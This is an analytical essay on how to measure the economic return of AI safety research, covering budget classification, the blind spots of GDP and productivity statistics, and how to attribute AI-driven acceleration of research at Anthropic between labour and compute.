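By intent, all three projects count, so safety's share of the budget is 25 percent and its average social return is 32 percent. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, only the monitoring counts. The share drops to 5 percent and the return rises to 40 percent, although the lab has done exactly the same research. (Anthropic's figure of 6 percent leaves out mixed work, so it is closer to the strict rule.)

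A compromise would be to divide each project's cost between safety and capability in proportion to its gains from each. For training on human ratings, avoided harm makes up 45 of the 105 in gross gains, so 43 percent of the project's cost would count as safety spending. Doing the same for the other projects gives an overall safety share of 15 percent. But the split is arbitrary, because the lab couldn't have bought the safety part on its own for 43 percent of the price.

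Ignoring the harm from faster progress would double the average return when projects are counted by intent, from 32 to 64 percent. If training on human ratings caused $150 million of that harm instead of $75 million, its social return would be −30 percent, but the lab might still make a good profit on it. Mixing the rules would cause an even bigger error. Dividing the harm avoided by all three projects ($90 million) by the strict measure of safety spending ($50 million) would give a return of 180 percent.

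### The case against strict exclusion

In the invented budget, the strict rule excludes the project with the highest social return. This could easily happen in practice, because a safety method reduces risk only if labs use it, and they are more likely to use one that also improves their products.

Suppose there are five labs of equal size. One method halves the risk from a model but makes it slower, so only one lab adopts it and the average risk falls by 10 percent. A second method cuts the risk by only 20 percent but makes the model more useful, so all five labs adopt it and the average risk falls by 20 percent. The strict rule would count only the first method as safety research, though it lowers the average risk less. If capability compute were also capped, labs would have a reason to cut back on the second method.

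*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a way to avoid classifying every project. The group thinks most research will probably mix safety and capability. It suggests requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have less reason to disguise capability research as safety research.

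A requirement to publish everything might also lead a lab to keep its best code out of its safety experiments, making the results less relevant to the models it sells. AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if labs spent all of it on capability. The minimum could rise to about 25 percent if the research turned out to help safety without advancing capability too much. In its projections, the group assumes that putting 25 percent of compute into safety research would advance capability as much as putting another 5 percent into capability research. That assumption matters because *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that committing to a fixed safety share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

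The argument from usefulness makes a weaker case for outside funding, because a lab may well pay for such work anyway. A foundation or government would probably do more good by funding mixed research that no lab would develop alone but that labs would adopt once it existed. The method in the earlier example, which cost $50 million and saved each of five competitors $30 million, would qualify as long as the harm from any faster progress didn't outweigh the savings.

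## Would the benefits of safety research show up in measured productivity?

Some would, but probably not the largest ones. Safety research can affect gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, through three channels:

- Work that makes AI models reliable enough to use can raise measured output.
- Work that delays or restricts models can lower it.
- Work that prevents a disaster leaves no trace, because GDP measures what people produced and takes no account of losses that never happened.

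The first channel matters because people avoid tools they don't trust. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that misuse and malfunctions can slow the adoption of AI. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom only check claims that an AI model has processed. A more reliable model halves the checking, so 950 people do other work instead of 900. If output rises in proportion, the insurer produces 5.6 percent more with the same staff. That gain goes into the residual, the part of growth that capital and labour don't explain, even if the lab charged nothing for the improvement.

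Safety work can easily reduce measured output more by delaying models than it raises it by making them more reliable. Suppose a new model would add 0.1 percent to the output of a $30 trillion economy, or $30 billion a year. Holding it back for six weeks of safety work costs about $3.5 billion of output. Statisticians would count that loss but record nothing for any accidents the delay prevented. If more reliable models added $1 billion in the same year, safety work would appear to have cost the economy $2.5 billion, even if the delay was well worth it.

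Economists know of this bias from research on pollution. Brandt, Schreyer and Zipperer (2014) point out in *Productivity Measurement with Natural Capital and Bad Outputs* that when a country uses some of its inputs to reduce pollution instead of producing more, the usual statistics understate its productivity growth.

### The effect is smaller than the errors in the data

Suppose safety research costs $2 billion a year in the same $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American economy. At a social return of 50 percent, close to what economists find for ordinary company research, each year's spending adds $1 billion to yearly output, or 0.003 percentage points of growth. At a return of 1,000 percent, it adds $20 billion, or about 0.07 points. Both figures are generous because they are calculated as if the whole gain were measured output and none of the spending just replaced obsolete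 knowledge.

Official productivity figures are much less precise than that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the American figures, used better source data to raise its estimate of the 2024 residual for private businesses from 1.3 to 1.5 percent (*Revised total factor productivity 2024*, 2025). This correction of 0.2 percentage points is 60 times the smaller effect and three times the larger one. Safety research would have an effect of that size only if the $2 billion earned 3,000 percent a year.

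Revisions to quarterly growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, are larger still. In *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) compared the first estimates for 2000 to 2015 with the figures five years later. The two differed by an average of 1.64 percentage points in either direction, and the first estimates were on average 0.32 points too high. More recently, growth in the last quarter of 2025 was revised from 2.8 to 1.8 percent (RTTNews, 2026), and growth in the following quarter from 0.8 to 0.3 percent (Quartz, 2026).

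The quarterly figures overstate the problem because statisticians express them as yearly rates, which makes any error about four times as large. When BLS looked at growth over a full year, the revisions between the first and third estimates had a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points, which is still nearly five times the effect of safety research with a 1,000 percent return.

Perfect data would not solve the problem either, because productivity growth varies for many other reasons. BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts the residual for private businesses outside farming at 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Suppose causes unrelated to safety research make yearly growth vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. A common rule of thumb is that an effect should be at least twice its standard error before anyone takes it seriously. The number of years of data needed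 is then

years = (2 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

For the larger effect (0.067 points before rounding), that comes to 900 years. For the smaller one, it is 360,000.

Safety spending may be much more than $2 billion, but even $20 billion a year at a 50 percent return would add only 0.03 percentage points to growth.

A clearer effect would be hard to find even by looking only at the AI industry. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, explain that national statistics mix AI with other software, computer equipment and IT services, and that the largest companies don't report their AI business separately. They also think AI's effects on productivity are still too new to assess reliably. Some benefits may also fall outside the main labour productivity series, which, as Glaser and his coauthors note, leaves out about a quarter of GDP, including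 government and most non-profit organisations. For example, the figure would not rise if a city government stopped making mistakes because its AI model had improved.

### A decade without a catastrophe

A longer record helps much less with the third channel. Suppose research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and never causes a catastrophe itself. Out of 200 versions of that decade, 198 had no catastrophe coming, so the research makes no difference. In one, the catastrophe happens despite the research. In the other, the research prevents it.

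People therefore observe a different outcome in only one case in 200, and even then they see an ordinary decade that they cannot distinguish from the other 198.

A safe decade is therefore very weak evidence that the research worked. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the research halved the risk and that it did nothing. A safe decade had a 99.5 percent chance of happening in the first case and a 99 percent chance in the second, so their confidence that the research worked should rise from 50 percent to 50.1 percent. It would take about 436 safe decades in a row to reach 90 percent. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it should lower their confidence only to 33 percent, because half the risk would remain even if the research had worked.

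The research could still be very good value. If the catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, halving the risk is worth $150 billion on average, while ten years of safety spending costs $20 billion.

When the record for one country is too short, economists often compare many countries. This works for car accidents, which are common everywhere and mostly affect only the country where they happen. Comparing countries wouldn't help with a catastrophe that struck all of them at once, because data from all of them would provide no more evidence than data from one.

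### What national accounts leave out

Even a disaster that did happen might barely show up in GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, explains that GDP covers current production, so it falls when a disaster interrupts production, but the destruction of buildings and machines from earlier years doesn't directly reduce it. Rebuilding counts as investment, and statisticians can't separate it from other construction. They list the destroyed assets elsewhere in the accounts as disaster losses.

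Suppose a cyberattack by AI agents destroys $50 billion of equipment and stops $10 billion of production. GDP first falls by $10 billion. If companies replace the equipment using domestic workers and factories that would otherwise have been idle, GDP then rises by $50 billion. In total, GDP is $40 billion higher than it would have been without the attack, although the new equipment only replaces what was destroyed. Research that prevented the attack would therefore have made GDP lower.

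Deaths reduce GDP only through the loss of the victims' work, and growth accounting subtracts that loss when it measures productivity. Suppose a disaster kills 1 percent of the population and leaves every machine intact. If labour's share of income is 65 percent, output falls by about 0.65 percent. Labour's contribution is also −0.65 percent, so subtracting it leaves a productivity residual of zero. Output per person rises by about 0.35 percent because each survivor has more capital to work with. In the Jones and Summers calculation, which relies on income per person, this would count as a small improvement.

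GDP also leaves out much of what people value. The System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring it, draws a boundary around the production that counts. A draft chapter for its 2025 edition, the United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, places unpaid housework, personal relationships and many benefits of the natural environment outside that boundary. GDP doesn't include the feeling of being safe either. If a free chatbot starts giving more honest answers, its users are better off but nobody pays more, so GDP doesn't directly change.

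Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can “scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income”. IPSP (2026) quotes him in a paper on alternatives to GDP. According to an earlier draft of the United Nations chapter, statisticians routinely give the same warning.

Spending on protection causes a different distortion. When a household pays $100 a year for a service that blocks AI-written scams, GDP includes $100 of consumption. When a company subscribes to the same service, it has higher costs and no more to sell, so its measured productivity falls. If safety research made these scams rare, the household could spend the $100 on something it enjoys and be better off, but GDP would be the same.

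A lab's spending on research also counts as investment, so it adds to GDP whether or not the research works. It then becomes part of the capital stock. BLS includes research and development in its measure of capital, and it contributed 0.7 percentage points of that measure's 2.7 percent growth in 2024. Research that only prevents a disaster adds to capital without adding to later output, so it slightly lowers the residual.

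### Counting pollution as a bad output

Economists have partly solved this problem for pollution. They treat it as a second output, which factories produce along with their goods and which has a negative price. Gu, Hussain and Willox, in *Environmentally Adjusted Multifactor Productivity Growth for the Canadian Manufacturing Sector*, show how to include it in growth accounting. For a single kind of harm, their method comes down to

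adjusted productivity growth = ordinary productivity growth + harm share × (output growth − growth in harm)

The harm share is the value of the harm divided by what remains after subtracting it from the value of output. Suppose an industry sells $100 billion of services and its AI systems make mistakes that do $5 billion of harm to other people. The harm share is 5 ÷ 95, or 5.3 percent. If sales grow by 3 percent in real terms with no extra inputs, ordinary productivity grows by 3 percent. If the harm also falls by 10 percent, adjusted productivity grows by 3.7 percent.

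Most pollution isn't bought or sold, so economists have to estimate a shadow price for it. Gu and his coauthors estimated it as the output a factory gives up when it emits one tonne less. They could do this because Canadian law requires large polluters to report their emissions, and Statistics Canada could link those reports to each factory's sales and costs. From 2004 to 2012, productivity adjusted for emissions grew faster than ordinary productivity, mostly because factories polluted less for each unit of output.

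But the estimated prices depended heavily on the choice of equation. When the three researchers tried a more flexible one, almost none of the results were statistically significant, and pollution often had a positive price, as if customers wanted it.

The OECD's *Environmentally Adjusted Multifactor Productivity* applies the approach to 49 countries and 12 gases from 1996 to 2018. Emissions fell in 33 of the countries, so ordinary statistics understated their growth. The size of the adjustment depends on which pollutants economists include. Brandt and his coauthors included only three and found a small adjustment.

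Using these shadow prices for AI has a serious problem. They measure what it costs the polluter to cut emissions, not the harm emissions do to everyone else, and the OECD warns against treating the result as a measure of welfare. The equivalent price for AI would be what labs give up to make their models safer. A lab that ignores harm to outsiders won't give up much, so the price would be too low, and the adjusted figure would leave out most of the benefit that separates the social return from the private one.

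Another approach is to price the damage itself. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated how much harm each extra tonne of air pollution does and multiplied it by the tonnes each industry emits. The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the paper compares this to how national accounts value ordinary goods, by multiplying price by quantity. For several industries, including coal-fired power plants and sewage treatment, the damage was greater than the value the industry added to the economy.

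Muller, in *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy*, extended the calculation to 60 years. Air pollution damage equalled roughly 30 percent of American output after the Second World War and less than 10 percent in 2016. GDP minus this damage therefore rose from about 70 to more than 90 percent of GDP, which works out at around 0.4 points of extra growth a year. Before the Clean Air Act of 1970 it had grown more slowly than GDP, and afterwards it grew faster. So a reduction in harm can be very large without appearing in the ordinary figures, and economists can measure it if they have the right data. (They would still have to work out how much of it was due to research and how much to regulation.)

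Applying the method to AI would require a yearly measure of observed harm and a price for each unit of it. The method suits pollution because pollution happens every day and instruments can measure it. The observed quantity of catastrophic AI harm will be zero in every year until a catastrophe happens, so its calculated value will also be zero in those years, however high the price per unit.

Economists could use expected harm instead of observed harm. Suppose they put the chance of a $30 trillion catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year. The expected harm is then $30 billion a year, and research that halves it adds 0.05 percentage points to adjusted growth in the year the risk falls. If they put the chance at 1 percent, the same research adds about 0.5 points. The result depends almost entirely on the risk estimate rather than on the growth statistics.

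### Adding the value of longer life

Nordhaus had earlier done something similar for health. In *The Health of Nations* (2002), he added the value of longer lives to the growth of ordinary consumption, using estimates of what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. He found that over the twentieth century, longer life was worth about as much to Americans as the growth in all other goods and services.

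Small changes in death rates have large effects in accounts like these. In a country of 330 million people, a drop in the yearly death rate of 0.01 percentage points means 33,000 fewer deaths. At $10 million per death avoided, that is worth $330 billion, or 1.1 percent of a $30 trillion output. Safety research that prevented 100 deaths a year would produce $1 billion of benefits, a 50 percent return on $2 billion.

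But nobody could see those 100 deaths in the national total, because about 3 million Americans die every year. Health accounts that cover AI would need to count the deaths and injuries AI systems cause, but death certificates give a medical cause and don't usually show whether an AI system played a part.

Accounts that add the value of longer life would also need an estimate of how many people would have died without the research. Nordhaus could compare death rates at the end of the century with the much higher ones at the beginning. Much safety research, however, is meant to stop a new danger from raising death rates. If nobody ever uses AI to make a biological weapon, life expectancy stays where it was, and the accounts show no gain. Measuring the benefits of medical research is difficult for the same reason when a vaccine stops an outbreak before it spreads.

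### Where the method could still work

Growth accounting could still measure the value of research that reduces frequent harms, provided someone records the harms and some companies benefit earlier than others. Faulty outputs are probably the harm best suited to this. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year and its AI agents complete 10 million tasks, of which 2 percent go wrong. Each mistake costs $40 of staff time to fix. If a new alignment method halves the number of mistakes, the company saves $4 million a year and its productivity rises by 4.2 percent.

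Suppose 100 such companies adopt the method and 100 similar ones don't. If productivity growth varies across companies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference in average growth between the two groups has a standard error of 1.4 points. The effect is three times that, so economists would have a good chance of detecting it. The combined saving is $400 million, about 0.001 percent of national output, which would be too small to detect in the national figures.

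Companies that adopt a new method early may be better managed, so their productivity might have risen without it. A lab could avoid this problem by first giving a model improved with the method to a random half of its business customers. A few months of data from such a trial could reveal more about the method's value than national statistics.

Outages could work much the same way, because companies already log when a service fails and can estimate the sales they lose. Fraud is harder to measure. Bengio and his coauthors report that criminals' use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how often it happens and how much harm it does are limited. Theft also transfers money without reducing output, so productivity figures would mostly reflect the time and money that people spend on prevention and recovery. Victims' losses and distress would have to be measured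 separately.

These estimates would cover only part of the social return. A comparison of customers leaves out people who never use the product and rival labs that copy the method, although economists could try to include the rivals by measuring technological closeness, as Bloom and his coauthors did. Companies also already have good reasons to pay for fewer mistakes and outages, so the comparison works best for the research that labs are least likely to underfund.

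## Can growth be credited to new knowledge when AI does part of the research?

Growth can be credited to new knowledge only in part when AI does some of the research. Economists can still measure how much faster output grows than the inputs they record. But AI is now both an input to research and a product of it, and the share of growth economists credit to AI can nearly double depending on how they treat the computing power it uses.

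### AI in the national accounts

Most spending on AI first enters the US national accounts as capital. A new data centre counts as investment, as do its chips and software. So does a lab's research spending, including what it pays to rent computers for training a model. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that a personal chatbot subscription adds to GDP directly, while a company's subscription adds to GDP only if it helps the company produce more.

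Investment in information technology grew at yearly rates of 36, 20 and 5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter it added more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth, but many of the servers were imported, and GDP excludes imports. After subtracting imports, the contribution was about 0.3 points in the first quarter and averaged about a fifth of all growth over the nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues also added up what technology industries produced, including services sold from existing data centres, and found that it accounted for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Both figures show where spending and production took place, not how much new knowledge contributed to growth.

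Imported servers can temporarily lower the residual, because they add to the country's capital as soon as they arrive but add nothing to output until they are in use.

Once AI chips are running, the error can go the other way, and growth accounting can credit too much to new knowledge. A rack of advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to operate, and it rents for at least $6.6 million a year. If an economist estimates the yearly value of the rack's services from its purchase price, with 5 percent for interest and 30 percent for depreciation, the result is about $1.6 million. The other $4.8 million of net rent goes into the residual as if it were new knowledge, although much of it may reflect a shortage of racks.

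### The productivity J-curve

Companies also make investments that nobody records. To get much out of AI, they have to clean up their data, retrain staff and reorganise work. Suppose a company produces $100 million a year, and for two years its employees spend 5 percent of their time on these changes. Output falls to $95 million with the same staff and equipment, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. In the third year everyone returns to ordinary work and the changes start to raise output. It reaches $102 million, so measured productivity rises by 7.4 percent.

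Both changes are misleading. In each of the first two years the company produced $95 million of goods and about $5 million of reorganisation, so its productivity never fell. In the third year it earned an extra $2 million on the $10 million it had invested, a return on capital that the accounts don't include. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

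The official American residual fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, which would fit the dip because technology investment was booming. But we can't tell from one weak year whether a rise will follow. If it does, some of the rise will be a delayed return on unrecorded work, and economists who credit it all to AI research will overstate the return on that research.

### What makes newer models more useful?

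An experiment avoids many of these problems because researchers control who gets which model. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report or analysing test data. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each person was randomly assigned to work either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced people in the same profession judged the answers, and participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer, plus another $15 if it was good.

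People finished faster with newer models. Merali then split the yearly improvement in two, much as Solow had split economic growth:

total improvement = 0.0069 a month × 12 = 8.3 percent a year

contribution of compute = 0.0608 × log₁₀(6.1) = 4.8 percent a year

remainder = 8.3 − 4.8 = 3.5 percent a year

The 0.0608 is the estimated saving in time from a tenfold increase in the compute used to train a model, and training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year. Merali calls the remainder algorithmic progress and reports a split of 56 percent for compute and 44 percent for algorithms. (The arithmetic above gives 58 and 42, which also appear in the paper's discussion.)

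The split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain. Merali reports a p-value of about 0.31 for the effect of compute, which means the standard error is about as large as the estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly −4 to 14 percent a year, so the data are consistent with compute explaining none of the improvement or all of it. The comparison behind the 0.0608 estimate also didn't hold release dates constant. Newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gain credited to compute may come from algorithms.

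The remainder called "algorithmic progress" also includes better training data and alignment work. So a lab that paid experts to write better examples would appear in this experiment to have made algorithmic progress, just as one that invented a better training method would. Merali also lists user learning as part of the remainder. Random assignment should limit its effect, since people with more AI experience were equally likely to get an old model or a new one, but it could still matter if most of them were more used to the newer models' style.

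The result also depends on how output is measured. Compute seems to account for more than half of the progress in speed, but the quality of assisted work did not improve, so there is no gain in quality to attribute to compute or anything else. On analytical tasks, models working alone scored much higher as their compute increased, and the best scored above 6 out of 7. People using those same models averaged about 4.3, no better than people using weak ones.

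Data may matter more than the name suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the rest might come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. These innovations are awkward for any split between compute and algorithms. Suppose a new method adds 1 point to a small model's test score, ten times the compute adds 4 points with the old method, and the two together add 9. The method's share is 11 percent if we introduce it first and 56 percent if we introduce it last. (The scores are invented.)

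### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

The same difficulty arises inside a lab, where AI now does some of the work of improving AI. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much difference this makes. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number.

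According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

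It is also hard to distinguish a lasting change of pace from one very good model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found that the data also fit a jump followed by a smaller but real acceleration, with progress at 1.63 times the old pace.

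Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration across the industry to April 2024, around the time labs began to develop models that reason at length before answering. If another new method arrived in late 2025, a comparison of dates would wrongly credit its effect to AI's part in the research.

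*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

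### Two ways to divide the acceleration

Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and METR's 80 percent of that increase is 0.72. So AI by itself would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.18.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this gives AI credit for extra computers. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. This research compute is separate from the compute for training the final model, which METR had ruled out. If AI lets researchers come up with twice as many ideas, the lab has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

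software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress. For the same reason, if AI multiplies labour by K, a lab that can buy chips at a constant price will also multiply its compute by K. The lab buys chips until the next one is just worth its price. When AI doubles the labour, the next chip is worth more than its price until the lab has twice as many chips.

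Progress then also rises by a factor of K, so K must be 1.72. The extra labour multiplies the pace by 1.72^0.55, or 1.35, and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.72^0.45, or 1.28, for a combined factor of 1.72. Taking logarithms, the usual way to divide such a product, gives labour 55 percent and compute 45 percent. Since METR credited 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, AI's share falls to 44 percent (0.55 × 80), compute gets 36 percent, and 20 percent goes to other causes.

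That result is sensitive to how much compute the lab added. The table shows the formula's results under other assumptions, with the 20 percent for other causes held fixed.

| Assumption | AI's labour | Extra research compute |
|---|---|---|
| No extra compute because of AI | 80% | 0% |
| Each doubling of compute doubles the price of the next chip | 62% | 18% |
| Compute doubles when labour quadruples | 57% | 23% |
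| Compute rises in proportion, but exponents are 0.7 and 0.3 | 56% | 24% |
| Compute rises in proportion (Tadepalli) | 44% | 36% |

The second row may be more realistic than the last, because chips are scarce and a lab that wants more for research may have to take them from training or from paying customers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, goes further, saying that only labour has accelerated and compute has kept growing at its old rate. If that is true of Anthropic's research compute, the first row is right and Tadepalli's correction disappears. Davidson gives no figures for this, but the compute data that Anthropic proposes to publish could settle the question if they covered several years.

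### How much faster do researchers work?

The two attributions also imply that AI multiplied research labour by different amounts. If compute stayed on its old trend, AI must have multiplied labour by 1.72^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 2.7, to raise the pace to 1.72. If compute rose in proportion to labour, a factor of 1.7 was enough. A good measure of labour would therefore help to decide between the two attributions.

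AI researchers usually have a demanding measure of productivity in mind. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that AI helps the lab as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Nobody can observe this directly, but Anthropic can count lines of code. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

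Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to infer the overall gain from an eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the simplest model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The result barely depends on how easily code can replace other kinds of research work. If it can't easily do so, researchers will have moved time to other tasks, so AI must have sped up coding 23-fold for them to produce eight times as much code, and the overall gain is 2.75. If it can, they will have moved time towards coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough, and the overall gain is 2.9.

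Long-winded code is a bigger problem. In an earlier METR experiment, developers seemed to write about 1.8 times as many lines for the same job when they could use AI, though the estimate was rough. Adjusting for that lowers Kwa's figure to around 2. His own central estimate is 2.5.

Kwa's figure of 2.5 fits Tadepalli's attribution better than METR's once the effect of training compute is separated from research progress. If the capability index measured research progress alone, the figure would favour METR's attribution, which needs 2.7, over Tadepalli's, which needs 1.7. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models also improve because labs train them with more compute. If the improvement from training compute continues at its old rate, research has to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. By the formula above,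 AI would then have to multiply labour by 5 to 7 if research compute stays on trend, but only by 2.5 to 3 if research compute rises in proportion.

Cotra thinks the gain may be around 10, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. But self-reports can be badly wrong: in the METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The estimates of labour are therefore too far apart to determine how much of the credit belongs to compute.

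The answer affects how Anthropic applies its safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI helped much, and AI research, rather than more compute, plausibly explains the change. Someone therefore has to decide whether compute that Anthropic bought because of AI counts as AI or as compute. Tadepalli thinks attributing a large share of progress to compute also strengthens the case for laws that restrict it.

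### Why the shares aren't unique

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because one figure can describe what caused the acceleration and the other what a cap on research compute would do. Without AI, Anthropic might have had neither the extra labour nor a reason to buy the extra compute, and the whole 80 percent would have been missing. A cap holding research compute to its old trend would have left only the part due to labour.

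This ambiguity hardly mattered when Solow divided up ordinary growth. Suppose output is labour times compute. If each input rises by 1 percent, output rises by 2.01 percent, and only the last 0.01 percentage points could be credited to either input. But if each input doubles, output quadruples. Doubling labour alone would have produced a third of the gain, doubling compute alone would have produced another third, and the last third required both. Removing either increase therefore eliminates two thirds of the gain, so each input can be credited with 67 percent, for a total of 133 percent.

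Logarithms divide this gain neatly in half, as they divided Tadepalli's. They work whenever the formula consists of inputs raised to fixed powers and multiplied together. They stop working if each input limits what the other can do. For example, with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but less scope for substitution, the formula might be

progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)

With compute fixed at its old level of 1, even infinite labour would raise the pace only to 2.2, and doubling the pace would take 11 times the labour. Davidson argues that the recent speed-up rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck. It does rule out a formula in which extra labour adds nothing without extra compute, but it is consistent with the formula used here, because an 11-fold gain in labour is within the range that Cotra and Anthropic's staff report.

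Economists also have to decide what kind of input AI is. Claude is a product Anthropic sells and an asset it paid to create, and it also helps develop the next version of Claude. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and its AI does as much work as another 1,500. An economist who counts only people will find no growth in labour and attribute the entire gain in output to the residual. One who counts the AI's work as labour will find that labour grew by 150 percent, and may find no residual. A third could treat the model as capital, but would need a price for its services, and a lab doesn't pay itself for using its own model. Even with a price, the return on this capital would partly be a return on the past research that produced the model.

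Finally, as Griliches warned, research budgets respond to research results. AI labs move too fast for the usual remedy, looking at research from years earlier, to help much. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate during part of 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which speeds up research on the next model. If an economist finds that labs with bigger research budgets make faster progress, part of the reason will be that progress increased their budgets.

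### Crediting one safety finding

Each of these problems gets worse when the aim is to credit a single discovery. Suppose an interpretability team finds a way to catch mistakes that AI agents make when they run experiments. The lab's researchers waste less time on bad results, so the gain in labour from AI rises from 2 to 2.2. With research compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives a 5.4 percent speedup in progress. If the lab responds by buying 10 percent more compute, the total speedup is 10 percent. The team could claim either figure, but anyone using the second should subtract the cost of the extra compute.

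Findings also depend on each other. Suppose a lab would let its agents work overnight only if it could detect their mistakes, prevent sabotage and undo any damage. Three teams each spend $20 million developing a different one of these capabilities, and together they save the lab $30 million a year. Because losing any one would eliminate the savings, each team can truthfully say its work was worth $30 million a year, an annual return of 150 percent, even though the three projects together returned only 50 percent a year.

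The right figure depends on the decision. If the first two methods already exist, a funder considering the third should use 150 percent, because the $40 million spent earlier cannot be recovered. A funder starting from nothing should use 50 percent. Dividing the credit equally would give each team $10 million a year, which is a reasonable way to share a bonus but would lead a funder considering only the third method to undervalue it.

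So a funder often needs to know what changes when a finding is added to everything else a lab has, rather than the finding's share of the lab's progress. A lab could test this directly by giving the mistake detector to a random half of its research projects, keeping the projects' compute equal for a month, and comparing how many experiments produced usable results. In the second month, it could let both halves request more compute and compare how much more the half with the detector requested. The first month would measure the detector's direct effect, and the second would give some idea of the induced demand for compute, which METR and Tadepalli had to guess.

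Teams share code and ideas, so the half without the detector might also benefit from it, which would make the comparison understate its effect. The trial would also leave out most of the harm the detector prevented outside the lab. Some of the speed-up it measured could harm everyone else.

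## What is a reduction in catastrophic risk worth?

A reduction in catastrophic risk is worth the fall in probability times the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. This calculation is the main alternative to growth accounting, and it needs no growth statistics. When the catastrophe is human extinction, most of the loss is in lives, so economists first need a value for a life.

### The value of a statistical life

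Governments put a price on preventing deaths whenever they decide whether a safer road is worth building. They base it on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, since most people would give everything they had to avoid certain death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

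Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe what people do, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. American agencies mostly use wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

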